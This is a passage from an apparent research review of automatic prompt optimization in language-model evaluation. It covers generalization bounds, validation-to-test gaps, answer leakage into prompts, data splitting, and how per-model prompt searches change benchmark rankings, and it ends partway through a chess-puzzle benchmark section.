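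Akinwande and colleagues (2023) used such a prior and obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the true test error, but only with plenty of data. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report that the same approach gives useless bounds for most searches with fewer than 1,000 examples. They tightened the prior by giving the language model a description of the task before it assigned probabilities to the prompts. The description can be based on data, but the examples used to write it can't also be used to compute the bound. The theory also assumes that examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future questions, so it doesn't cover tasks where that distribution changes.

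Madras and colleagues tested these bounds on hate speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using at most 160 examples per prompt. The tightest bound guaranteed, with 90% confidence, an error rate below 46.8%, while the measured test error was 11.2%. Three of the six bounds were above 100% and so gave no information. The prompt with the tightest bound was "Is this hate speech?" A search for accuracy alone returned a much longer prompt about prejudice, group characteristics and intent to cause harm. The longer prompt's error rate was 8.7% on the search examples and 14.1% on the test set, compared with 13.1% and 11.2% for the short prompt.

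The theory predicts this pattern for short, natural prompts, but the pattern comes from a single dataset. The bound is a much weaker measurement than an ordinary test set. It mainly helps explain why a search over an enormous prompt space doesn't always overfit badly, since optimizer models mostly write prompts to which a language model assigns fairly high probability.

### Gains that shrink on new questions

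Researchers often call the selection examples the validation set. The difference between a prompt's gains on validation and test shows how much of the improvement fails to carry over. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured this difference for 17 edited prompts from searches on five benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the optimizer model and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini as subject models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test. Validation accuracy increased in 12 of the 17 searches, but in three of those 12, test accuracy fell by one question.

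The validation gain exceeded the test gain by an average of 2.7 points, but this average is uncertain because the validation and test sets were small. In individual searches, the gap ranged from about −9 to +18 points. Based on that spread, the standard error of the average is about 2 points, so these searches alone can't rule out an average gap of zero.

Selection may not be the only cause of the gap. Eight of the searches returned the last round's prompt rather than the one with the best validation score, yet their gap averaged 4.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the other nine. Seventeen searches are too few for a firm comparison. But from the second round on, the optimizer model could read the validation questions whose results had changed, so it may have fitted prompts to them.

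*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides a comparison with larger samples. It tests whether a model can tell real bibliographic references from fabricated ones. The search used GEPA to find prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on real and fabricated references. The seed prompt scored 70.0 on validation and 70.2 on test, so the two sets were about equally difficult. GEPA's prompt scored 80.0 on validation and 76.1 on test, so its gain over the seed prompt was about 40% smaller on test.

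The largest gaps come from *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune the two system prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. The score combines a check of the answer with the quality of the citations. They used 24 training tasks for feedback, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, with no topic in more than one set, and ran the whole search three times. The table shows gains in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

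| Search | Validation examples | Test examples | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, average of 17 searches | 14 to 32 | 30 to 66 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Fabricated references | 200 | 831 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Research agent, first run | 24 | 500 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| Research agent, second run | 24 | 500 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| Research agent, third run | 24 | 500 | 14.7 | 11.2 |

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to selection on a small, noisy validation set, and their figures support this. In the first run, the change in score from seed to final prompt had a standard deviation of about 32 points across the test tasks, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. With errors that large, choosing the best of a handful of candidates could inflate the winner's validation score by up to about 8 points, and ordinary chance could account for the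 rest of the 12-point gap. The gap varied from 3 to 16 points between runs, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract that amount from later validation scores.

A small net gain can also hide many changed answers. On LegalBench-Hearsay, which asks whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence law, Mitra and Mahmud's search raised GPT-4.1 Mini's validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. On the 49 test questions, the new prompt corrected seven wrong answers and made six correct answers wrong. With GPT-4o-mini, those counts were eight and nine. On six MMLU subjects, 54 of GPT-4o-mini's 393 results changed, for a net gain of eight correct answers.

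A model's output can vary from run to run, so some answers change even when the prompt doesn't. In one check, repeating an unchanged prompt altered only one of 42 results, while an edited prompt on the same benchmark altered ten, so most of those ten changes probably came from the edit. A search that chooses among such prompts using 25 examples will tend to favour the one that happens to correct answers on those 25.

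Mitra and Mahmud repeated the later rounds of the Hearsay search ten more times with GPT-4o-mini, starting from the same first revision. In half of the runs, they gave the optimizer model a report on its previous edit. Average validation accuracy rose in both groups, but average test accuracy fell by 5.3 points with the report and 5.7 without it, so the problem wasn't confined to one unlucky run. Their method couldn't return the seed prompt, even though it was better, because it never does so after accepting a revision.

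### Answers copied into the prompt

An optimizer model that reads questions and their correct answers can write the answers into the prompt. GEPA did this in Lumer and colleagues' first run. The two final prompts contained sections of "known benchmark facts" that paired training questions with answers and source addresses. These sections made up 52% of one prompt and 39% of the other.

The copied answers had little effect. Lumer and colleagues tested the final prompts on the same 24 training questions, where copied answers should help most, and the score rose by 9.0 points, close to the 7.9-point gain on new topics. On new questions about the training topics, the gain was 7.1 points for topics with copied answers and 15.4 points for the others, although with 48 questions in each group, chance could explain much of that difference. The copied answers also couldn't have raised the validation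 score much, because the training and validation questions came from different topics.

This finding may not apply to an ordinary benchmark. The agent already passed the answer check on 92% of the training questions with the seed prompt, so an answer key could not help much, and the rest of the score depended on citations. Copied answers could have a much larger effect if the test scores are based only on final answers and the model gets many questions wrong.

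Mitra and Mahmud tried to prevent copying by telling the optimizer model not to reuse any scenario it had seen, even with the names changed. They then checked whether the returned prompts shared any eight-word sequences with the benchmark. Sixteen of the 19 prompts shared none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a true/false answer pattern. This check can't detect paraphrased examples, and an optimizer model may not follow the instruction.

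### Test questions that reach the search

Mitra and Mahmud also measured what happens when the optimizer model can read the test questions. In a separate experiment on Hearsay, an earlier version of their method, with GPT-5 as the optimizer model, raised accuracy on 64 held-out questions from 68.8% to 73.4%, a gain of three correct answers. When the optimizer model received the same 64 questions as feedback, accuracy on them reached 95.3%, a gain of 17. This is a single run, but it shows that a text prompt can fit a small test set closely after two rounds of revision. The higher score is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new hearsay questions.

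Less obvious leakage can come from feedback on individual failures, which lets dataset details into the prompt. Kim and colleagues caution that prompt optimizers "leak by default" for this reason. When they ran GEPA, they told the optimizer model to describe failures only in general terms and not to copy author names, titles, citation keys or dataset statistics. The rule about copying made the prompt more general. They also kept the test set out of the search, which protected the score.

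Two sets can also share source material without sharing any questions. HALLMARK's fabricated references are altered versions of real ones, and 109 of the 244 in its hidden test set are based on papers that are cited correctly in the public data. An optimizer model that had read the public data could put the correct details into the prompt and make those fabrications easier to spot. The two public sets used in the GEPA experiment don't overlap in this way.

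An automatic audit can find copies and near-copies. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a study of methods for checking answers against a reference, compared 5,000 examples used to build its system with 8,295 evaluation examples. It found no question in both sets, and no pair of full examples (question, reference answer and candidate answer) sharing at least 90% of their words. The reference answers alone produced 64,091 matches, which the study didn't count as leakage because short answers naturally recur. Such an audit would have missed the overlap in HALLMARK's hidden set if the altered references differed enough from the originals.

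Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers who claimed to teach a model a task from a few examples had often used many more to choose the prompt and other settings. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the few examples allowed, the results were slightly better than with random choice and much worse than with choice based on a large validation set. The earlier scores may have been accurate for new questions, but the whole procedure had used more data than the few examples the model was said to learn from. For the same reason, an evaluator who reports a score from a prompt search should state the size of the search set.

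### Shifted tasks

A prompt can pass an honest held-out test and still do badly on a related task. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this "prompt distributional overfitting". They define it as a search that lowers the error on its own examples while widening the gap between that error and the error on a different set of questions. The gap for a prompt $p$ and a new distribution $D'$ is

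$$\Delta(p;D')=L_{D'}(p)-L_{\text{train}}(p)$$

where $L$ is the average loss, such as the share of wrong answers.

Fu and colleagues attribute overfitting to long prompts full of narrow rules. In an object-counting task, for example, a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables applies to very few questions, whereas "list each item before giving the total" applies to all of them. Their method, TextReg, filters out feedback that seems tied to one example. When an edit makes the prompt much longer or narrower, TextReg instructs the optimizer model to shorten or generalise the prompt. The optimizer model also estimates how narrow the rules are, so the method controls narrowness only roughly.

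Two optimizers, TextReg and the established TextGrad, searched for prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and on GSM8K's school mathematics. Their prompts were then tested on puzzles with five or seven objects and on two other mathematics sets. Four models took six tests each, so each optimizer's prompts were compared 24 times with a plain request to reason step by step. TextGrad's prompts scored below the plain request in 14 comparisons, above it in seven and level in three. They lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on the five-object deduction puzzles from 57.0% to 46.1%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the seven-object tracking puzzles from 48.5% to 66.7%. TextReg's prompts matched or beat the plain request in 22 of the 24 comparisons.

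The experiment changed the model as well as the task. The searches used Qwen2.5-7B as the subject model, and the prompts were then tested on four other models. Some prompts may have failed because they suited Qwen2.5-7B, not because they suited three-object puzzles. The results therefore probably overstate the effect of a harder task alone. An evaluator who searches separately for each subject model would avoid the mismatch between models.

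A score from a prompt search applies only to the task on which the evaluator measured it. If a search on three-object puzzles finds a prompt that scores 90%, and that prompt fails on seven-object puzzles, the model may still do well on them with a different prompt. Estimating the model's ceiling on seven-object puzzles requires a new search with seven-object examples.

### Splitting the examples

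The first step is to divide the search set into feedback and selection examples, as GEPA does, and to keep the test examples hidden from both the search and the person running it. With 200 questions, the evaluator might use 50 for feedback, 50 for selection and 100 for testing. At an accuracy of 60%, the test score has a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 3.5 if all 200 were used for testing. The selection scores have a standard error of about 7 points, so the search may also return a worse prompt than it would with more data.

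Searching on older questions can avoid that drawback. Mitra and Mahmud searched on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and kept all 30 problems from 2025 for testing. This works only if the older questions resemble the new ones, and 30 problems still leave a standard error of about 9 points at 60% accuracy. Another option is cross-validation, in which the evaluator divides the questions into five parts and runs five searches, each leaving out a different part for testing. Every question is used for testing once, but the five searches need five times the budget of one. The average score covers five different prompts, so it estimates how well the search procedure performs, not how well any one prompt does.

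Related questions should also be kept together. Lumer and colleagues grouped questions by source article and assigned whole groups to training, validation or test, so that facts learned from a question in one set couldn't help with a question about the same article in another. Their prompt improved results by 11.2 points on new questions about the training articles and by 7.9 points on questions about unrelated articles, so a random split might have overstated how well the gain carries over to new topics.

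Splitting a small benchmark by topic leaves few independent topics in the test set. Suppose the 100 test questions come from five topics with 20 questions each, and results within a topic have a correlation of 0.05. The 100 questions then give about as much information as 51 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 4.9 to 6.8 points. The search also uses fewer topics, so the prompt may lack rules that the other topics need. If the evaluator only wants to know about the topics already in the benchmark, a random split is better, provided no two questions are near-copies.

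The evaluator should then repeat the whole search with several random seeds, keeping the split fixed. In Lumer and colleagues' three runs, the test gain was 7.9, 13.0 and 11.2 points, a variation that a single search couldn't have revealed. Three searches use three times as much compute as one, but they need no extra questions. The evaluator should report the average and the range, because reporting only the best of the three test scores would reintroduce selection bias. Repeating the search doesn't reduce the error from a small test set, because every returned prompt is tested on the same questions.

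Before opening the test set, the evaluator should fix the prompts returned by the search, the scoring program and the maximum output length, then run each prompt on the test questions once. Trying five optimizers and reporting the best test score uses the test set for selection. If the scoring program can't read the model's answers, the evaluator has to repair it and disclose a second test on the same questions, because a small benchmark has no spare ones. Checking the output format on the selection examples beforehand makes this less likely. Holding out test questions doesn't help if the subject or optimizer model was trained on them, which is a risk with any public benchmark.

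Finally, the score and the gain over the seed prompt both need a confidence interval. For the gain, the evaluator compares the two prompts question by question. If the new prompt corrects $R$ answers and breaks $G$ on $n$ test questions, the gain is $(R-G)/n$ and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{R+G-(R-G)^2/n}}{n}$$

On Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini's new prompt corrected seven answers out of 49 and broke six, a gain of 2 points with a 95% interval from about −12 to +16. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the same model's new prompt corrected 12 answers out of 42 and broke two, a gain of 24 points with an interval from about 8 to 40. The formula is rough for samples this small, and it accounts only for variation from the choice of test questions, so variation between searches needs to be reported separately. Halving the width of either interval would take about four times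 as many test questions. Hearsay would need nearly 200, about twice as many as Mitra and Mahmud had for feedback, selection and testing combined.

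## How scores and rankings change when each model gets its own search

Giving every model its own prompt search changes a ranking only if some models gain more than others. Two studies ranked their models before and after such a search. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and neither study repeated any search.

### Six models on seven benchmarks

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* tested four commercial models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3 Mini) and two open ones (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B). Only o3 Mini is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem before answering even when not prompted to. The three general benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA and GSM8K. The four medical ones were MedCalc-Bench, Medec (finding errors in clinical notes), HeadQA and MedBullets (both exam questions).

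Each model was tested on every benchmark with five prompting methods. The HELM baseline prompt has no demonstrations and no request for reasoning. The DSPy template puts the same instruction into DSPy's standard layout, and the chain-of-thought version adds a request to reason step by step. The other two methods, random search over bootstrapped demonstrations (16 trials) and MIPROv2 (13 trials), search for a prompt by comparing candidates on at most 100 validation examples. HELM scored all the test answers the same way. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

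| Model | HELM baseline | DSPy template | Chain of thought | Random search | MIPROv2 | Best minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 7.0 |
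| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

The average gain from the baseline to each model's best method was about 6 points, but almost none of it came from the searches. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 60.5% at baseline, 61.4% with the DSPy template, 66.2% with chain of thought and 66.3% with the two searches. Asking the models to reason therefore accounts for 4.8 of the 5.8 points between the baseline and the searches. MIPROv2 scored higher than plain chain of thought in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, lower in 13 and the same in three, but these differences cancelled out on average.

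A controlled test on MedCalc-Bench supports this account. Both searches were run with and without chain of thought, keeping the instructions and demonstrations the same. Averaged across prompts, GPT-4o scored 19.9% without chain of thought and 26.8% with it, while Qwen3 4B scored 8.7% and 21.7%. On this benchmark, tuned instructions and demonstrations did not make up for the missing reasoning. Outputs were capped at fewer than 200 tokens, so the models could reason only briefly, and a higher cap might have increased the gain.

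The gain looks large partly because the baseline excludes reasoning. HELM's own leaderboard no longer excluded it on two of these benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) prompted every model to reason step by step. A leaderboard with that shared prompt already captures most of the gain from the searches. Chain of thought added 164 tokens to each question, while the searched prompts added about 1,800.

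Searching helped the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, slightly more, adding 1.3 to 1.4 points on average beyond chain of thought. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it scored 75.3% with chain of thought, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2. The last score is close to GPT-4o's 81.7% on the public leaderboard, but GPT-4o's prompt was not tuned.

### Selection bias and a failed search

The score for the "best-performing prompt" is the highest of five test scores, so it has some selection bias. The published 95% interval for each model's average is about ±3.3 points, which matches the mean of the seven benchmarks' separate intervals. That is too wide for an average over seven benchmarks, since combining the separate errors gives about ±1.3 points, or a standard error of 0.7. With that standard error, if all five prompts were equally good and their results on the same question had a correlation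 of 0.6, the best of the five scores would be about 0.5 points too high on average.

Selection bias therefore explains little of the 6-point gain. Chain of thought alone, with no choice among methods, raised scores by 5.7 points. The bias is larger on single benchmarks: with the same correlation, it is about 1 point for a test of 1,000 questions and nearly 2 points for MedBullets, which has 308. It raises every model's score by a similar amount, so most of it cancels when models are compared, but chance variation in each score can still determine the order of models with close scores.

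On MMLU-Pro, the prompt that MIPROv2 returned lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% at baseline to 56.5%, while chain of thought raised it to 68.5%. MMLU-Pro provided only 35 training and 35 validation examples, whereas DSPy recommends at least 200 for MIPROv2. With 35 examples, each candidate's score has a standard error of about 8 points. If two prompts' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.6, a prompt that is 12 points worse than another still has about a 5% chance of winning a single comparison, and a higher chance of winning one of several. An evaluator who reported only MIPROv2's result would have ranked Llama last of the six models on this benchmark, 12 points behind Qwen3 4B.

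Using GEPA as the optimizer reversed that order, with Llama scoring 63.4% on MMLU-Pro and Qwen3 4B scoring 55.1%. Gemini led GPT-4o by 6.6 points with MIPROv2 but trailed it by 3.7 with GEPA. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* takes the GEPA results as a sign that the choice of optimizer matters less than the general finding that rankings can shift. The reversals are also a reason for caution about rankings based on searched prompts, because those rankings can depend on the optimizer. GPT-4o scored 73.2% with GEPA, higher than with any of the five main methods, so its best score from those five was below its prompt ceiling.

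### Which models changed places

When each model used its best method, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude by 77.1% to 76.3% at baseline, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best methods. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini went from leading Claude by 13 points to trailing it by 0.6. The order of the six models' overall averages did not change, although the gap between first and last shrank from 23 points to 13.

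Six models form 15 pairs, so seven benchmarks give 105. The next table shows how many of these pairs changed order between three ways of ranking the models, based on the published scores.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Baseline to chain of thought | Chain of thought to best of five | Baseline to best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
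| Medec | 597 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPQA | 446 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| HeadQA | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MedBullets | 308 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 | 13 |

Giving every model the same prompt to reason changed the model rankings on the same five benchmarks. Picking each model's best method then reversed the order of seven pairs of models. In all seven, the two models scored within three points of each other before and after the change. With 1,000 questions, differences that small are hard to tell from chance, even before allowing for variation between searches.

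Most of the 13 reversals from baseline to best are also uncertain. Assuming the models' errors are independent, only one pair has a gap of about two standard errors or more both before and after the reversal. That pair is Gemini and Qwen3 4B on GSM8K. Gemini led by 84.0% to 80.2% at baseline, but Qwen3 4B led by 91.9% to 84.2% with each model's best prompt. Chain of thought alone also put Qwen3 4B ahead, by 88.7% to 83.1%.

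### Five models on academic and business tasks

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford and the software company SAP, found much more reordering. It tested five models from 2024, labelled A to E for confidentiality, on eight datasets. Three were public (GSM8K, OpenBookQA and five subjects from MMLU). The other five came from SAP's products and covered routing requests to a digital assistant, answering questions about documentation, giving product advice, turning requests into database queries, and extracting data from delivery notes.

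Sadjoli and colleagues ran TextGrad on all eight datasets, using GPT-4o as the optimizer model that criticises and rewrites the current instruction. Each search made 24 revisions, and a revision replaced the current instruction only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation examples. On the public datasets, they also used MIPRO to tune instructions and demonstrations together, and compared the results with a default prompt containing randomly chosen demonstrations.

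They measured the change in ranking with Kendall's tau. For $n$ models, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Five models form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking gives $(9-1)/10=0.8$, and each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2. With only five models, a single value means little, because two unrelated rankings have a tau between −0.4 and 0.4 about 77% of the time.

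| Dataset | Test examples | Tau with TextGrad | Tau with MIPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | 833 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Database queries | 56 | 0.00 | n/a |
| Assistant routing | 158 | 0.95 | n/a |
| Documentation questions | 61 | 0.53 | n/a |
| Product advice | 74 | −0.40 | n/a |
| Delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 | n/a |
| Mean | | 0.23 | 0.36 |

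A mean tau of 0.23 means that nearly four in ten pairs of models are reversed. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that prompt optimization greatly affects rankings and should be a standard step when a company chooses a model for an application. The same calculation for the six models on HELM's benchmarks gives a mean tau of 0.75, which means that about one pair in eight is reversed. Small samples, unreadable answers and failed searches explain much of the difference between the two means.

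Even a change between equally good prompts can reorder models, because each prompt gets slightly different questions right. Let $g$ be the gap between two models' scores and $s$ the standard error of each model's change in score. If the changes are independent and average zero, the chance that the two models swap is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a new prompt changes 10% of the 300 results on GSM8K, with as many gains as losses expected. (In Mitra and Mahmud's MMLU search, 14% of results changed.) Then $s$ is 1.8 points, and two models that are 2 points apart swap 22% of the time. The five models' default scores on GSM8K ranged only from 80.7% to 85.0%. Adding up the chances for all pairs gives about 1.8 expected reversals and an average tau of 0.56. If the searches also vary in quality, with a standard deviation of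 2 points, the expected tau falls to 0.42. The actual tau was 0.11, with four reversals, so chance could account for roughly half of them. Without repeated searches, nobody can say which half.

On OpenBookQA, four of the five models scored between 95.0% and 97.4% with the default instruction, a range of 12 questions out of 500. The fifth, Model A, scored 66.4% with the default instruction, 97.4% when the same prompt included random demonstrations, and 96.8% with the tuned instruction. The scoring program looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and Model A probably gave correct answers to most questions from the start but in a form that the program couldn't read. Three of the five reversals on this dataset involved Model A.

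All three reversals on the delivery notes also came from a single model. Model B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, moving it from last place to second, while no other model gained more than 2.5 points. In the example that Sadjoli and colleagues print, Model B returned empty values until the tuned prompt corrected this. On GSM8K, the scoring program takes the last whole number in the output. Model D lost credit for a correct answer of 91 trees because its last sentence then mentioned "10 years". The tuned instruction asked for the final answer at the end, and Model D's score on the dataset rose by 11.7 points.

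These are real improvements for a company, because software that reads the output would fail on the same answers. But as with Phi-4's unreadable outputs, a more tolerant scoring program might have removed much of the change in rankings on these datasets without any search.

Some searches made the ranking less accurate. On GSM8K, Model C scored 92.7% with random demonstrations but 82.3% with the prompt MIPRO found, and Model E fell from 92.7% to 88.3%. Model C's prompt ceiling must be near 92.7% or higher, so its searched score was about 10 points too low as a best-case estimate. These falls, combined with Model B's own gain, moved both models below Model B. Keeping the default prompt as a candidate, and choosing it when the search found nothing better on the validation set, might have prevented this.

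Two of the datasets provide weaker evidence than the others. The test set for database queries is all 56 available examples, 54 of which the search also used for training and validation, so it wasn't held out. For MMLU, the published table repeats the GSM8K scores in three of its four columns, and the reported tau of 0.40 can't be checked against them.

### Reasoning models and other results from 2026

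A model that already reasons should gain less from a prompt that asks it to, and the results for o3 Mini fit this expectation. Its average rose 2.3 points with the DSPy template, before the prompt asked for reasoning, and neither chain of thought nor the searches raised it further. GPQA and GSM8K accounted for 2.0 of those points. The template changes the prompt's layout but not its instruction, so the gain may have come from clearer answers.

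Prompt search still improves newer reasoning models on some tasks. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts. On 250 problems from the MATH benchmark, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On 500 HotpotQA questions, GEPA improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt.

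The two gains in mathematics had different causes. Giummarra and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to complete answers in the required form. Qwen's gain remained when they counted only the problems it had answered under both prompts, so the tuned prompt seems to have led it to more correct solutions. The size of such gains also depends on the seed prompt. In a pilot with a carefully written seed prompt, neither GEPA nor a second optimizer, SkillOpt, found an improvement.

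SkillOpt writes a document of advice that the model reads before each question. On HotpotQA, the document raised Qwen's score on the selection examples from 62.0 to 77.6 but lowered Qwen's held-out score by 3.2 points. DeepSeek's held-out score fell by 6.2 points. A ranking based on these searches would have penalised the models for the optimizer's mistakes.

*p1* (2026) offers an explanation for why results vary so much between tasks. On a uniform task, such as following instructions, a good system prompt helps with many examples, so its average score stands out. On a mixed set of reasoning problems, a prompt may help with some and hurt others. The candidates' average scores are then almost identical, which gives the search little basis for choosing between them, even with a large budget. Searching on two problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition produced a prompt that also worked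 on other reasoning benchmarks. Prompts can therefore help on such tasks even when a standard search fails to find them.

The most direct test of prompt search against simpler prompting found no average gain from search, but it used an older model that doesn't reason unless prompted to. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions from each of six datasets, which covered arithmetic, logic, navigation, reading, social situations and fact checking. Their search followed the general approach of PE2, an earlier method. In each of three rounds, the optimizer model read the questions answered incorrectly with the current prompt and wrote revised instructions.

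| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 74.5 |
| Searched instruction (100 to 300 search examples) | 74.0 to 74.3 |
| Fixed demonstrations (100 to 300) | 76.9 to 77.8 |
| Five similar examples retrieved for each question | 75.8 to 78.3 |

If a new prompt changes 10% of the 1,200 results, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of 0.9 points. An average gain of more than about 1.5 points from this search is therefore unlikely. The plain prompts included an instruction to give only the answer, and the optimizer model had to preserve the output format, so the search had little opportunity to add written reasoning. Its failure is consistent with the MedCalc-Bench result, where searches without reasoning barely improved GPT-4o's performance.

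Krazius and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the best and second-best configurations on any dataset they tested. But they didn't test whether the searched prompts differed significantly from the plain ones, and a test with 200 questions per dataset could miss gains of several points. The retrieval method had the highest average, but it gives each question its own examples, so its score doesn't estimate what a single prompt can achieve. The study also used only one subject model, so it can't show whether rankings change. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, several of them from 2026, and found that some scores rose, some stayed the same and some fell.

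### How far single-prompt rankings mislead

Good evidence shows that one shared prompt can misrank models on a single benchmark when it prevents them from reasoning or when the scoring program can't parse some of their answers. A better shared prompt and a scoring program that accepts more answer formats would correct much of this misranking. There is far less evidence that each model also needs its own search. In the HELM comparison, prompt search after adding chain of thought reversed the order only for pairs of models with close scores. In the SAP study, the effect of better prompts can't be separated from the effects of chance, formatting and failed searches.

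Rankings can differ between leaderboards even when neither tunes its prompts. Xu and colleagues compared their MMLU-Pro scores with those on another leaderboard for the same benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro led GPT-4o by 72.9% to 71.2% on their leaderboard, but GPT-4o led by 74.7% to 70.3% on the other. Differences in the prompt, the sample of questions or how answers were extracted could have contributed, so a two-point lead on either leaderboard isn't enough to show which model is better.

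Tuning the prompt for only one model distorts a ranking more predictably. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which convert text into vectors for uses such as search, on a leaderboard that lets developers specify their own prompts. One model rose from fifth place to third when it got its best prompt and all the others kept their defaults. When the others got their worst prompts instead, every model in the study could reach first place. A developer's tuned score therefore isn't comparable with a rival's default score.

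An experiment would have to compare separate searches with a shared chain-of-thought prompt, and repeat each search, to show that separate searches improve a ranking. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, both score near 75%, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that each model's scores vary across repeated searches with a standard deviation of 2 points, somewhat less than in Lumer and colleagues' three runs. With one search per model, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.1 points. Averaging over five searches per model reduces this to 1.9 points, but a true gap of 3 points would still often be hard to distinguish from chance.

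## Fairness across model families

One reason to use prompt search is to compare model families fairly. (A family is the set of models from one developer.) A shared prompt may happen to suit one family, whereas a shared search lets every model have a prompt of its own. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every model gets the same search, with the same optimizer, seed prompt, examples and budget.
2. That search comes equally close to each model's prompt ceiling.
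3. Differences in searched score therefore reflect differences in prompt ceiling.

An evaluator can guarantee that every model gets the same search by running the same software with the same settings. Whether the search comes equally close to every ceiling depends on how the models respond, and the conclusion stands or falls with that premise. Let $g_A$ be model A's shortfall, the gap between its prompt ceiling $C_A$ and the expected score of the prompt that the search returns. For two models, the expected difference in searched scores is

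$$\mathbb{E}[\hat S_A-\hat S_B]=(C_A-C_B)-(g_A-g_B)$$

The difference between two models' scores after the search matches the difference between their ceilings only if both scores fall short of their ceilings by the same amount. Suppose both models score 60% with the seed prompt and have a ceiling of 80%. The search recovers 90% of the possible gain for model A and 50% for model B, so A scores 78% and B scores 70%. The search created this eight-point gap between models with equal ceilings. The models had correctly tied with the seed prompt, so the search made the comparison worse even though it brought both scores closer to the ceiling. The search could also hide a large true difference. If it always recovers half of B's possible gain, B would outscore A only if B's ceiling were above 96%.

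Nobody can measure the shortfalls directly, but a better prompt from another source shows the least by which a search fell short.

### Six optimizers and eight models on chess puzzles

The chess benchmark of Lesort and colleagues provides such evidence for models from several providers. They split 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess evenly between prompt search and testing. The subject model receives a position in text notation, the side to move and a list of the legal moves, and must return one move. Each puzzle requires one to five moves, and the model solves it only if every move matches the reference solution.

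Every search started from the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." and used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimizer model. Lesort and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of the comparison. It solved 55% of the test puzzles, far more than any subject model.

Three of the six optimizers, GEPA, MIPROv2 and BootstrapRandomSearch (random search over bootstrapped demonstrations), work as described earlier. BootstrapFewShot also adds bootstrapped demonstrations, and neither it nor BootstrapRandomSearch uses an optimizer model. COPRO rewrites the instruction using only scores. SIMBA samples several answers to the same puzzle, compares the successes with the failures, and adds either a written rule or a successful answer to the prompt. Lesort and colleagues ran each combination of model and optimizer three times, except SIMBA on Jev 1.13. Jev picks one of the listed moves instead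 of writing text, and lacks a setting that SIMBA needs. The 141 searches and all the testing cost about $800.

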